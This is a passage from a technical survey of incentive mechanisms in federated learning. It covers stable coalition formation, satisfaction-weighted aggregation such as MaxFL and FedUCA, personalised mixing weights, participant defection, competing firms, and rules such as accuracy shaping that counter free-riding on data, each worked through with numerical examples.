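At the end, no merger of whole groups that respects the rules would benefit anyone. This is weaker than core stability, because it doesn't rule out part of one group leaving with part of another. Chen and colleagues also assume that a participant never does worse when its group grows. This assumption is reasonable in their set-up, where a participant uses only the updates that help it, but it removes the conflict that made the three hospitals' choices hard. The worst-case running time grows as $3^{n/3}$, which is trivial for 10 participants and impractical for 100.

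In tests with ten participants and randomly assigned rivalries, most existing methods did worse than local training, while FedEgoists usually did slightly better than it. When each participant had only two of the ten image categories in CIFAR-10, local training scored 80.5%, FedEgoists between 80.7% and 82.5% depending on how common rivalries were, and federated averaging between 37% and 64%. With a milder split of the same images, FedEgoists beat local training by 1 to 5 points. On a harder collection with 100 categories, FedEgoists scored 2.7 points below local training in one test.

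Chen and colleagues also used intensive-care records from ten hospitals, five large and five small, and assumed three rivalries among the large ones. FedEgoists put eight hospitals in one group and two in another. The average ROC-AUC for predicting deaths rose from 0.580 with local training to 0.748, compared with 0.726 for the best alternative, and nine of the ten hospitals did better than they did alone. The scores for individual hospitals are too noisy to show reliably which ones gained. One hospital's score rose from 0.36, which is worse than guessing, to 0.91, and some scores varied by more than 0.3 between runs. The alternatives were restricted to smaller groups, so part of FedEgoists' advantage comes from its merging step.

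Other recent methods use different information to form groups. In *ICBAC* (2026), a security design for supply chains, each participant submits a list of friends it is willing to train with. The mechanism guarantees a core-stable grouping and gives nobody a reason to lie about its list, but only if participants regard every non-friend as making a group worse. In *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (2026), each participant averages its model only with those whose weights are within a set distance of its own, and unusual participants stay by themselves. This method ignores preferences, so members may not want to stay in their groups.

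### Stable groups on a budget

A server that can pay participants can change which groups they prefer. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, designs payments that guarantee that a stable grouping exists. The server assigns a value $v_{ij}$ to every pair of participants, positive if they work well together and negative if they don't. It pays each participant so that the participant's utility equals the sum of its pair values with the other members of its group, which means both members of a pair get the full value.

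The payments work because every move that benefits the mover raises the sum of the pair values inside all the groups by the amount the mover gains. Suppose $v_{12} = 2$, $v_{23} = 3$ and $v_{13} = -4$, and that participants 1 and 2 are together. If participant 2 moves to participant 3, it gains 1 and the sum rises from 2 to 3. Participant 1 won't follow, because its utility in the group of three would be $2 - 4 = -2$. There are only finitely many groupings, so the moves must eventually stop. Nobody then wants to move to another group, even one that could not refuse them, which is a stricter condition than individual stability.

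The payments must also be affordable, meaning that the members' utilities can't add up to more than the group's surplus, which is the value of its model minus the costs of the server and the members. A stable grouping can meet this condition and still have low welfare. For example, a server that wrongly set a negative value for two highly compatible participants would keep them apart while staying within its budget, and the lost welfare could be arbitrarily large. Hasan proves that the welfare of the best stable grouping falls short of the maximum by at most the surplus that the server would keep in the welfare-maximising grouping.

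Hasan tested this with four participants, each with between 800 and 3,200 CIFAR-10 images. Four participants can form 15 groups and can be divided into groups in 15 ways. Hasan trained every group 25 times for each of five random draws of the data, and so could check every grouping. In the main setting, the payments led to the grouping with the highest estimated welfare in all five draws. The grand coalition's welfare was 26% lower on average. When each group's surplus was instead split equally among its members, three of the five draws had no stable grouping, and participants kept switching groups in a cycle.

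However, in three of the draws the best grouping had everyone training alone, and in the other two it had one pair and two participants alone. On average, welfare when everyone trained alone was within 3% of the highest possible. The tests are therefore better evidence that the payments avoid bad groups than that they create good ones. When Hasan made accuracy worth a fifth as much, two of the draws failed the requirement that each participant be viable alone. In the other three, requiring stability lowered welfare by 4% to 23% of the highest possible.

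The pair values also have to be right. Training each pair together and measuring the improvement gave the correct sign for 27 of 30 pairs. A method that needs less computation, checking whether two participants' gradients point in similar directions, got only 18 right, and all 12 mistakes were incompatible pairs that it rated as compatible. Methods that group participants by similarity may therefore put incompatible participants together. Checking every possible group becomes impractical as participants are added, because there are 15 groups for four participants, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Hasan's server must also know every participant's costs, so the problem of private information returns if a participant can misreport them.

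## Can training be changed so that more participants accept the result?

Participants who dislike the pooled model can look for another group, and a server with money can pay them to stay. The server can also change the training by looking for a model that satisfies more participants, giving each participant its own model, or stopping participants from leaving before training ends.

### Counting satisfied participants

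*Maximizing Global Model Appeal in Federated Learning* (Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average loss with a count of satisfied participants. Participant $k$ accepts a model $\theta$ if the loss $F_k(\theta)$ is below a threshold $\rho_k$ that it sets, such as the loss of a model it trained alone. A model's "global model appeal" is the share of participants that accept it.

Gradient descent cannot maximise this share directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count as it was. Cho and colleagues' method, MaxFL, therefore uses the sigmoid function, which turns the gap between a participant's loss and its threshold into a score between 0 and 1:

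$$s_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(F_k(\theta)-\rho_k)}} .$$

The score is near 0 if the model easily satisfies the participant and near 1 if it comes nowhere near. MaxFL minimises the average score, whose gradient is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} q_k\,\nabla F_k(\theta), \qquad q_k = s_k(1-s_k).$$

The server still averages updates, but it weights each one by $q_k$. This weight is largest, at 0.25, when a participant's loss equals its threshold. It falls to 0.105 when the loss is 2 above or below the threshold, and to 0.007 when it is 5 above or below. A participant whose loss is far from its threshold in either direction gets little weight because a slightly lower loss wouldn't change its decision.

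Giving little weight to a hopeless participant is riskier than giving little weight to a satisfied one. A satisfied participant's weight goes back up if the model drifts away from it, but a hopeless participant's weight falls even further as its loss rises. Suppose three participants have losses $x^2$, $(x-1)^2$ and $(x-8)^2$, and each accepts any loss below 1. The average loss is lowest at $x=3$, where the losses are 9, 4 and 25 and nobody is satisfied. From there, MaxFL moves to $x=0.5$, which satisfies the first two with losses of 0.25 and raises the third's loss to about 56. If training had started at $x=8$, it would have stayed there and satisfied only the third participant. Cho and colleagues prove only that MaxFL approaches a point where the gradient of its objective is zero, which need not be the point that satisfies the most participants.

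MaxFL can also fail to satisfy participants that the group would like to keep. A hospital with plenty of good data can train a good model alone, so its loss threshold is low and therefore hard to meet. Its updates may get little weight even though they are among the most informative.

Cho and colleagues tested MaxFL with participants who could leave. They used 100 participants with images of clothing and 500 with images of handwritten characters, and trained for 200 rounds. Everybody took part when selected in the first ten rounds, and after that only while the pooled model met their threshold. Each participant's threshold was the training loss of a model it had trained alone for 100 steps. The table gives the final model's accuracy, with the share of participants that accepted it in brackets. "New" participants took no part in training.

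| Method | Clothing, trained | Clothing, new | Characters, trained | Characters, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 43.7% (4%) | 43.1% (7%) | 35.2% (2%) | 37.1% (6%) |
| PerFedAvg (personalised) | 46.6% (5%) | 46.0% (7%) | 34.8% (0.3%) | 36.9% (0.8%) |
| qFFL (favours participants with high losses) | 29.9% (0%) | 19.6% (0%) | 16.0% (0%) | 5.4% (0%) |
| MaxFL | 70.9% (37%) | 74.5% (39%) | 57.3% (25%) | 55.6% (31%) |

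Cho and colleagues summarise MaxFL's gains as 22–40% for participants who trained and 18–50% for new ones. These are percentage points, and the upper ends come from comparisons with qFFL, which did much worse than federated averaging. Compared with the best of the six alternatives, MaxFL gained 22 to 24 points for participants who trained and 18 to 29 for new ones.

Even so, between 61% and 75% of participants rejected MaxFL's model, often because they had a much better one of their own. In a separate test on the clothing images, each new participant used whichever model met its requirement, its own or the pooled one. Average accuracy was 98.8% with MaxFL and 98.5% with federated averaging, so the participants' own models must have been about 98% accurate, probably because each had only a few kinds of clothing to tell apart. MaxFL therefore greatly improved the server's model but did little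 for participants who could train their own.

MaxFL also resists one kind of lying. When 5% or 10% of participants reported falsely high losses and sent noisy updates, accuracy fell by less than five points, because MaxFL gives little weight to participants whose reported loss is far above their threshold. A dishonest participant who knew the formula would instead report a loss equal to its threshold, which gets the maximum weight.

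### Asking participants what they would accept

Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, have each participant tell the server how its satisfaction depends on its weight in the average. One round of their method, FedUCA, works like this:

1. The server sends out the pooled model and tells each participant the weight that its own update had in it.
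2. The participant subtracts its own contribution, which leaves the model that the others would have produced. It then mixes its own model back in at various weights and tests each mixture on held-out data.
3. It fits a curve to the results, which usually peaks somewhere between no influence and total influence. It sends the server the three numbers that describe the curve, plus the lowest accuracy it will accept.
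4. The server chooses the next round's weights so that participants clear their minimums or, where this is impossible, so that the shortfalls are as small as possible.

In the tests, a participant sent an update only if the pooled model beat its own current model on held-out data. Federated averaging collapsed under this rule. The first average combined very different models and performed poorly, so most participants rejected it. The next average included fewer updates and was worse. The table shows results on CIFAR-10. IncFL is an earlier version of MaxFL.

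| Method | Accuracy | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 16.6% | 11% |
| IncFL | 32.4% | 10% |
| Federated averaging after five compulsory rounds | 47.7% | not reported |
| FedUCA, one set of weights | 63.8% | 29% |
| FedUCA, blend of five sets | 66.9% | 53% |

Five compulsory rounds recovered 31 points, so much of the collapse came from participants judging the model too early. A simple remedy for institutions would be a contract committing everyone to the first few rounds. FedUCA still did 19 points better than the compulsory rounds on CIFAR-10, though only about one point better in one of the two CIFAR-100 tests.

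In the version in the last row, the server draws up five sets of weights and uses a random blend of them. Yashwanth and colleagues argue that this can satisfy participants when no single set of weights can, but the blend is a single set of weights, so the server could have chosen it directly. The extra participation more likely comes from a safety margin, because the five-set version imposes a stricter condition than a participant needs in order to accept.

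Keeping more participants doesn't always give a better model. On the clothing images, IncFL had 35% participation and 37% accuracy in one setting, while federated averaging had 5% participation and 53% accuracy. FedUCA relies on truthful reports, and a participant could overstate its minimum.

### One mixing weight or many

A single model can satisfy only a limited number of participants when their data conflict. In Cho and colleagues' tests, training the federated averaging model for five steps on each new participant's own clothing images raised the share who accepted it from 8% to 39%. The same training raised the share for MaxFL only from 55% to 56%.

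Donahue and Kleinberg compare two kinds of personalisation in their hospital model. In the "coarse-grained" kind, a hospital averages its own estimate with the pooled one, choosing a weight $w$ for its own and giving the pooled one $1-w$. In the "fine-grained" kind, it chooses a separate weight for every other hospital's estimate.

Three hospitals have 30 measurements each and a fourth has 300, with $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ as before. All four are above the threshold of 10 measurements, so a single pooled model would be worse for each of them than training alone. A small hospital's error would rise from 0.333 to 1.48. With personalisation, each hospital does better by joining than by training alone. The table gives the weights in a small hospital's best mixture, calculated from Donahue and Kleinberg's formulas.

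| Arrangement | Own estimate | Each other small hospital | Large hospital | Small hospital's error | Large hospital's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | – | – | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| Three small ones, one mixing weight | 83.3% | 8.3% | – | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| All four, one mixing weight | 83.9% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
| All four, separate weights | 80.8% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 0.269 | 0.0325 |

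The pooled estimate always gives the large hospital ten times the weight of a small one, and a single mixing weight cannot change that ratio. A small hospital would prefer nearly equal weights. The other hospitals' true means differ from its own by much more than their measurement noise, so averaging over several of them is better than relying on a very precise estimate of the large hospital's mean.

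With one mixing weight, the best $w$ is always below 1, so every hospital gains by joining and none would leave the grand coalition to train alone. But the three small hospitals would gain by leaving together, since their error would fall from 0.280 to 0.278. The grand coalition is therefore individually stable but not core-stable. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that when participants come in two sizes, a core-stable arrangement always exists, with either everyone together or the small participants in one group and the large ones in another.

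With separate weights, the grand coalition is best for every hospital. A hospital can use the same weights there as in any smaller group by giving the hospitals outside that group a weight of zero, so the grand coalition is at least as good. The best weights are always above zero, so the grand coalition is strictly better and is the only core-stable grouping.

This argument assumes that each participant knows its best weights. Donahue and Kleinberg's formula requires $\mu_e$, $\sigma^2$ and every participant's sample size, and it treats hospitals of the same size as equally useful. But some hospitals are more similar than others, and a participant with little data has trouble telling which.

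*Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Fermanian, Le Bars and Bellet, 2026) estimates the weights from data. Each participant sends out a summary of its data once, as 500 or 1,000 averages of random functions of its examples. The participant that wants a model then looks for a weighted mixture of the summaries that matches its own distribution, with a penalty on partners that look different. Federated averaging trains a model with those weights.

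Their guarantee is close to the one in the proof but weaker. A participant's error bound is no worse than the bound for training alone plus a smaller term, which shrinks as the participant's own data increase and grows with the logarithm of the number of participants. Adding a useless partner therefore weakens the bound slightly, because that partner might look useful by chance. The guarantee also covers only losses that a chosen mathematical family can represent, and the losses of neural networks fit such a family approximately at best.

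In one simulation by Fermanian and colleagues, 100 participants had ten data points each and belonged to two groups with different relationships to learn. Once the members of a group differed enough from each other, even a method that was given each participant's group did worse than local training. Their own method collaborated before that point and relied less on the other participants after it.

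*Personalized Collaborative Learning with Affinity-Based Variance Reduction* (Zhang and Azizan, 2025) describes a method that uses everybody's data, including data from dissimilar participants. In each round, a participant adds its own direction to the average of everybody's directions and subtracts a correction. The average has little noise, but following it alone would lead to the average solution. The correction is the direction that the participant's latest sample would give if the participant were solving the average problem. Subtracting it removes the bias towards the average solution and, if the participant resembles the average, also cancels most of the noise in the participant's own direction.

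After $t$ samples each, $n$ participants have an error of order $\max\{1/n, \delta\}/t$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 for identical participants to 1 for very different ones. With 100 participants and $\delta = 0.05$, the error is on the order of a twentieth of what a participant would get alone. At $\delta = 1$, collaboration neither helps nor hurts, apart from constants the formula omits. A participant unlike every other individual can still gain if it is close to their average. These results apply to linear problems, and the server needs information about how the participants' input distributions differ. Zhang and Azizan prove that estimating this from the data is in general too slow to preserve the gain.

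The proof also assumes that participants share their models honestly. Separate weights help here, because a participant can no longer improve its own model by distorting what it sends. A participant could still distort its model to harm a rival.

The last assumption is that sharing costs nothing. This matters a great deal in the four-hospital example because the large hospital's error falls by only about 2%, compared with 19% for the small hospitals. Any legal or computing cost that outweighed that 2% gain would keep the large hospital out. Personalisation can also add computation. In *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025), which recalculates the weights during training, each participant agrees to compute gradients for every other participant's model as well as its own.

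### Keeping participants until the end

MaxFL counts a satisfied participant as a success, but *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (2023) examines the problem that participants leave permanently once the current model is good enough for them.

A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how such a departure can spoil the final model. Participant 1's loss is $x^2$, participant 2's is $(x+y)^2$, and each leaves when its loss is 0.25 or less. The model $x = y = 0$ gives both a loss of 0. Training starts at $x = 0.6$, $y = 3$, where the losses are 0.36 and 12.96. One ordinary averaged step of size 0.1 moves the model to $x = 0.18$, $y = 2.64$. Participant 1's loss is now 0.03, so it leaves. Participant 2 continues alone for four more steps and leaves at $x = -1.05$, $y = 1.41$, where its loss is 0.13. Participant 1's loss on this final model is 1.10, three times as high as at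 the start. Participant 1 is unaffected because it kept an earlier copy, but the final model is bad for any newcomer whose data resemble participant 1's.

The paper's remedy, ADA-GD, identifies participants who are about to be satisfied and removes the part of the next step that would lower their losses. In the example, the server would change only $y$, because participant 1's loss depends only on $x$. When $y$ reaches 0, both losses are 0.36. One ordinary step then brings them to 0.23 and 0.18, so both participants are satisfied at the same time. The guarantee that nobody leaves early requires that the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) and that some model can satisfy everyone.

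ADA-GD withholds improvement from a participant that is nearly satisfied. In the example, participant 1 could still take one step on its own data, reach a loss of 0.23 and leave. The method is therefore best suited to participants with too little data to reach a satisfactory loss on their own.

Participants also leave to avoid the burdens of staying, such as lost privacy. In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025), three participants who lost some privacy in every round all stopped after round 10. Their accuracy on the full range of test data then fell sharply, because each was training only on its own part of the data. When an incentive rule kept their benefits greater than their burdens, they stayed for all the rounds.

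Participants may also be able to rejoin after leaving. *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a model in which participants estimate their own means and decide at every stage whether to join. Under its assumptions, an equilibrium group has a fixed number of participants, whose means are next to each other, and nobody leaves a smaller group. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, participants adjust how much data they use in every round, and the server updates their weights to match, so participation and the model settle together.

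Competitors may have a further reason to leave, which is that a better model for a rival can cost them revenue. Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024), in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, study two firms that sell predictions to the same customers. If their models have qualities $q_h$ and $q_l$, with $q_h$ the higher, and both firms set their best prices, their revenues are

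$$U_h = \frac{4q_h^2(q_h-q_l)}{(4q_h-q_l)^2}, \qquad U_l = \frac{q_l q_h(q_h-q_l)}{(4q_h-q_l)^2}.$$

Both firms have zero revenue when their qualities are equal, because they undercut each other until the price reaches zero. Suppose the firms start with qualities of 0.8 and 0.4, and pooling their data would allow a quality of 0.9.

| Arrangement | Stronger firm's quality | Weaker firm's quality | Stronger firm's revenue | Weaker firm's revenue |
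|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collaboration | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.131 | 0.0163 |
| Full sharing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the weaker firm shares | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.158 | 0.0176 |
| Both share, the stronger one partly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.0187 |

Federated averaging amounts to full sharing, so both firms would leave. Werner and colleagues propose a stepwise method. In each round, the stronger firm improves its model with the weaker firm's help, and then the weaker firm improves, but not so much that the stronger firm's revenue falls. Neither firm loses revenue in any round. Unless the weaker firm's model is too good at the start, training ends at the pair of qualities that maximises the product of the two firms' revenue gains. The weaker firm wouldn't want to catch up completely anyway, because its revenue falls once its quality passes four-sevenths of its rival's.

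The method assumes that the two firms exchange losses and gradients honestly. It also serves the firms better than their customers, who could have had two models of quality 0.9 for almost nothing.

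## Why do participants hold back data, and can the model itself be the reward?

Data cost money to collect and label, and sharing the information in them can compromise privacy. A participant that can use everybody else's data has less reason to collect, label and share its own, even if all participants want the same model.

*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) is the standard analysis of this problem. Its motivating example is a law that makes self-driving car companies share their driving data. Because every data point requires a person to drive somewhere, the companies might respond by driving less.

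### What a participant collects alone

In this model, all participants draw data from the same distribution, so heterogeneity plays no role. A model trained on $m$ data points has accuracy

$$a(m) = \max\left(0,\; a_{\text{opt}} - 2\sqrt{k/m}\right),$$

where $a_{\text{opt}}$ is the accuracy that unlimited data would give and $k$ measures how hard the task is. The formula is a simplified version of a standard guarantee from learning theory. Each data point costs $c$, in the same units as accuracy, so a participant's utility is $a(m) - cm$.

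One more data point raises accuracy by about $\sqrt{k}/m^{3/2}$. A participant working alone collects data until this gain has fallen to $c$, which gives

$$m^* = \frac{k^{1/3}}{c^{2/3}}, \qquad u^* = a_{\text{opt}} - 3(kc)^{1/3}.$$

With $a_{\text{opt}} = 0.95$, $k = 1$ and $c = 0.001$, the 25th data point adds about 0.008 to accuracy, well above its cost, but the 100th adds only 0.001. The participant therefore stops at 100 points, with an accuracy of 0.75, a cost of 0.10 and a utility of 0.65.

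Some tasks are too expensive for anyone to attempt alone. The utility $u^*$ is positive only if $c$ is below $a_{\text{opt}}^3/(27k)$, which is about 0.032 here. A model also needs more than $4k/a_{\text{opt}}^2$ data points, about 4.4, before its accuracy rises above zero. (The paper misprints both thresholds, with 3 in place of 27 and with $4a_{\text{opt}}^2/k$ for the minimum amount of data.)

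### Why free sharing adds no data

Suppose there are ten such participants, and the server gives everyone a model trained on all the data, as in ordinary federated learning. One more data point improves everybody's model, but the participant that collects it compares only its own gain with its own cost. If the total is below 100 points, somebody gains by collecting more, and if it is above 100, everyone who contributes would gain by collecting less. The ten therefore collect 100 points in total, the same number each would have collected alone.

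If the costs differ, the participant with the lowest cost collects all the data. It stops when another point is worth no more than its own cost of collecting one. By then, another point is worth less than it would cost anyone else, so the others collect nothing, and the lowest-cost participant ends up with the amount it would have collected alone. Karimireddy and colleagues call this "catastrophic free-riding".

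Without sharing, ten car companies with these numbers would collect 1,000 points between them. With compulsory sharing they would collect 100, and every company's accuracy would still be 0.75, so the public would not get safer cars. The companies would be better off because they would save most of the cost. Their average utility would rise from 0.65 to 0.74, however they divided the work. If they split the 100 points equally, each would have 0.74. If one company collected them all, it would have 0.65 and the others 0.75.

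The companies could also do better. Each new point raises accuracy for all ten, so collecting more is worthwhile until a point adds only 0.0001 to accuracy, a tenth of its cost. That happens at 464 points in total, where accuracy is 0.857. If each company collects 46 points, each has a utility of 0.81.

Free sharing also doesn't help with tasks that nobody would attempt alone. Suppose a data point costs 0.04. If a participant collected data alone, its best choice would be 8.5 points, for an accuracy of 0.27 at a cost of 0.34, so it collects none. Under free sharing, only the participant with the lowest cost would contribute, and it would bear the whole cost, so it collects none either. This argument applies only when one participant's cost is strictly the lowest. Ten participants with identical costs could split the 8.5 points for a utility of 0.23 each, and none would gain by changing its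 share. But if one participant's cost were even slightly lower, the others would leave the work to it and the arrangement would collapse.

### Accuracy shaping

Karimireddy and colleagues propose to reward data with accuracy instead of money. The server can always give a participant a model that is worse than the best one available, by training it on only some of the data or by adding noise to it. In accuracy shaping, the server announces in advance how good a model each contribution will earn. For participant $i$, contributing $m_i$ points, the accuracy is

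$$
\begin{cases}
a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i \le m_i^*,\\
a(m_i^*) + (c_i+\varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^* \le m_i \le m_i^{\max},\\
a\left(\sum_j m_j\right) & \text{if } m_i \ge m_i^{\max}.
\end{cases}
$$

Up to $m_i^*$, the participant gets a model as good as its own data would give. It would have collected this much anyway, so it needs no reward. Beyond $m_i^*$, collecting more data would not improve the participant's own model enough to cover the cost. The server therefore adds just enough of the other participants' data that each further point raises accuracy by slightly more ($\varepsilon$) than it costs. At $m_i^{\max}$, the promised accuracy reaches that of the pooled model, so the server has nothing better to offer and the participant stops collecting data.

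In the example, $m^*$ is 100 and the middle part of the rule rises by 0.001 per point. When all ten participants contribute $m$ points each, the promised accuracy meets the pooled model's at

$$0.95 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{10m}} = 0.75 + 0.001\,(m-100),$$

which gives about 261 points each. The total is about 2,609 points and the accuracy is 0.911. The table shows what one participant gets for various contributions if the other nine contribute 261 each.

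| Points contributed | Accuracy, free sharing | Utility, free sharing | Accuracy, shaping | Utility, shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.667 | 0.617 |
| 100 | 0.910 | 0.810 | 0.750 | 0.650 |
| 200 | 0.910 | 0.710 | 0.850 | 0.650 |
| 261 | 0.911 | 0.650 | 0.911 | 0.650 |
| 350 | 0.911 | 0.561 | 0.911 | 0.561 |

Under free sharing, the participant does best by contributing nothing. Under shaping, every contribution between 100 and 261 gives it the same utility before the bonus, and the bonus makes 261 the best choice. All ten participants then get the full pooled model, so the server never has to carry out its threat to hand out worse models.

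No other rule could collect more data. Each participant can get a utility of 0.65 alone, so the ten together must get at least 6.5 or somebody will leave. If they collect $M$ points and all receive the best possible model, their utilities add up to $10\,a(M) - 0.001M$, which falls below 6.5 when $M$ exceeds 2,609. Payments between participants wouldn't change this sum.

The threat gets stronger with more participants, but only up to a limit. With two participants, each would contribute 200 data points, and even in a very large group nobody would contribute more than 300.

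### More data or more welfare

Collecting the most data is a different goal from making the participants as well off as possible. The arrangements compare as follows in the ten-participant example.

| Arrangement | Points collected in total | Accuracy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Free sharing | 100 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Highest welfare | 464 | 0.857 | 0.81 |
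| Accuracy shaping | 2,609 | 0.911 | 0.65 |

Accuracy shaping gives participants the best model but no more utility than they would have alone, because the burden of collecting extra data cancels their whole gain from collaborating. They would be better off under free sharing. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that free access gives better welfare in the short term, but argue that collecting the most data is better in the long term and that the gain goes to the people who use the model, such as car passengers.

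Moving from 464 points to 2,609 raises accuracy by 0.054 but lowers the ten participants' combined utility by 1.6. To make up for that loss, the rest of society would have to value the extra accuracy about three times as much as the ten participants do together. That seems plausible for a model that prevents car deaths, but much less so for one that predicts which advertisement someone will click on.

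A server can use the same kind of threat to maximise the participants' welfare. Suppose anyone who contributes at least 46 points gets the pooled model, and anyone who contributes less gets a model trained on its own data. If the other nine contribute 46 each, the tenth gets a utility of 0.81 by doing the same. It would get at most 0.61 by contributing less and 0.65 by leaving, and contributing more would lower its utility. So the highest-welfare outcome is a Nash equilibrium too. The model can serve as the reward whether the server aims to maximise welfare or data, and utility is low under accuracy shaping because the server chooses to collect as much data as possible.

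Under accuracy shaping, a company still benefits from finding a cheaper way to collect data. Participants with lower costs have to contribute more before they get anything in return, and each further data point earns them less accuracy. But everyone's utility is the same as it would be alone, and alone a participant with lower costs does better.

### Getting started

Accuracy shaping can make it possible to train a model even when collecting the data would cost too much for any participant alone. With ten participants and a cost of 0.04 per point, it can lead each to contribute about 20 points, giving an accuracy of 0.81, whereas free sharing would normally produce no model.

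However, when a participant's data aren't worth collecting alone, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because the server then has no extra data to offer. The paper's main theorem is that the equilibrium is unique, but Karimireddy and colleagues allow for this exception in a later remark. They think participants are unlikely to end up there because their utility would be lower. That argument is weak, since by their own result accuracy shaping leaves each participant with the utility it would have alone, which is zero here, so only the tiny bonus gives participants a reason to prefer the equilibrium in which they contribute.

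The other suggestion, that the server commit to contributing some data of its own, is better. Five points would be enough in this example, because the rule would then make it worthwhile for one participant to contribute about 11, and the server could offer more to the next. A server that aims to improve participants' welfare could also ask for only four points each, which would give everyone a utility of 0.47 and a strong reason to coordinate.

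### Costs the server cannot check

The server has to know each participant's cost in order to set the rule. That may be reasonable for driving a car or labelling an image, where outsiders can estimate the cost, but many companies keep their costs secret.

Suppose the other nine participants contribute 261 points each, and the tenth convinces the server that its cost per point is 0.002 when it is really 0.001. The server calculates that this participant would collect only 63 points alone, and offers it 0.002 of accuracy for each further point. The participant reaches the pooled model after 169 points, and its utility rises from 0.65 to 0.74.

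Karimireddy and colleagues extend the rule to the case where each participant's cost is either low or high and the server knows only how likely each is. The server offers a worse model for a smaller contribution, meant for high-cost participants, and the pooled model for a larger contribution, meant for low-cost ones. The first option has to be bad enough that low-cost participants don't choose it. To leave low-cost participants no gain at all in the example, the server would have to set the first option at 78 points for an accuracy of 0.728. A participant with a cost of 0.002 would then contribute 78 points instead of 169 and get a model with an accuracy of 0.728 instead of 0.910.

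The server can make the small option more generous, but then it has to let low-cost participants keep some of the gain, called an information rent. How generous it should be depends on how common high-cost participants are. Either way, it collects less data than it would if it knew everyone's costs.

### Data that differ, and data that are fake

Karimireddy and colleagues call their assumption that all data points are interchangeable a significant limitation. When participants' data differ, threatening to withhold the pooled model has little effect on a participant with unusual data, which might do better with its own model, but it could strongly affect one with common data.

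The model also does not account for fake data. Suppose one of the ten participants sends 261 points that the server cannot recognise as fake and that add nothing to the pooled model. Its accuracy falls from 0.911 to 0.909. The nine honest participants then each have a utility of 0.648, slightly less than the 0.650 they would have alone, so they would rather leave. The group in the model of Capitaine and colleagues unravelled for the same reason. Accuracy shaping also leaves no margin for the legal cost of joining. A server could fix both problems by asking for somewhat less data than the maximum.

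Federated learning makes the problem harder because the server never sees the data and cannot count them. A participant can also train its update on a handful of examples, wait for the pooled model, and then fine-tune it on all its data. Kong, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Incentivizing Federated Learning*, point out that the participant would get almost all of the benefit this way.

Their remedy doesn't require anyone to report costs or amounts of data. In every round, the server tests each participant's uploaded model on a small set of examples of its own and ranks the results. It sends each participant the average of its own model and all the models ranked below it. The best of ten participants gets an average of all ten models, and the worst gets its own model back. (Reputation scores, which carry a participant's record over from round to round, build on a similar idea.)

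Kong and colleagues prove that participants contribute at least as much data under this rule as under ordinary federated learning. They contribute all their data if each extra point gives them access to enough of the other participants' data, but the amount required can be large. In the ten-participant example, when the pool already holds 2,609 points, one more point raises accuracy by only 0.0000075. To be worth its cost of 0.001, that point would have to give its contributor access to about 132 points from other participants.

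The proof also assumes that access grows smoothly with a participant's own contribution. Under a ranking, a participant gains more access only by overtaking another, so the top participant has a reason to contribute just enough to stay on top. Because the server's test examples represent everybody's data, a participant with unusual data may rank low however much it contributes.

### Learning what a contribution earns

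Both rules assume that participants can predict what they will gain from contributing. When data arrive in batches over a long period, participants could find out by trial instead. A participant could share part of each batch, fine-tune the returned model on the rest, and gradually share more of the kinds of data that led to better models. The server could add random noise to each participant's copy of the model, with less noise for participants whose data get more weight in training.

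If the weights add up to one, ten equally useful participants have a weight of 0.1 each. Noise in proportion to one minus the weight would then be at 90% of its maximum for all ten, even if they all shared everything. The server can correct for this with a curve that cuts the noise sharply as the weight rises from zero. But because weights are relative, nobody's copy would become less noisy if all ten doubled their contributions. If the server adds independent noise to each copy, the ten participants could also remove about two thirds of it by averaging their copies.

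### Participants who only need to reach a target

Accuracy shaping works because participants always want more accuracy. But a hospital might need only a model that is right 90% of the time. It would then want to reach that target with as little data as possible, and offering it higher accuracy would not persuade it to collect more.

*One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) studies participants of this kind. It defines two kinds of equilibrium, both of which let every participant reach its target. In a stable equilibrium, no participant could contribute less and still reach its target. In an envy-free equilibrium, no participant could swap contributions with someone who contributes less and still reach its target. An envy-free equilibrium always exists, since everyone can contribute the same amount, but it may be wasteful.

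A stable equilibrium may not exist. Suppose participants A, B and C each contribute either one sample or none, and each needs a perfectly accurate model. A sample from A reveals everything that A and B need, a sample from B reveals what B and C need, and a sample from C reveals what C and A need.

1. One sample is never enough. If only A contributes, C is left guessing.
2. If A and B both contribute, everyone reaches the target, but B can stop because A's sample already covers it.
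3. C then has to contribute, and now A can stop because C's sample covers it.
4. B has to contribute again, which lets C stop, and so on without end.

The example depends on each participant demanding perfect accuracy. If each needed only 87.5% accuracy and could decide at random whether to take a sample, there would be an equilibrium in which each takes one with probability one half. A participant would guess only if neither of the two relevant samples had been taken, which happens a quarter of the time, and half of its guesses would be right.

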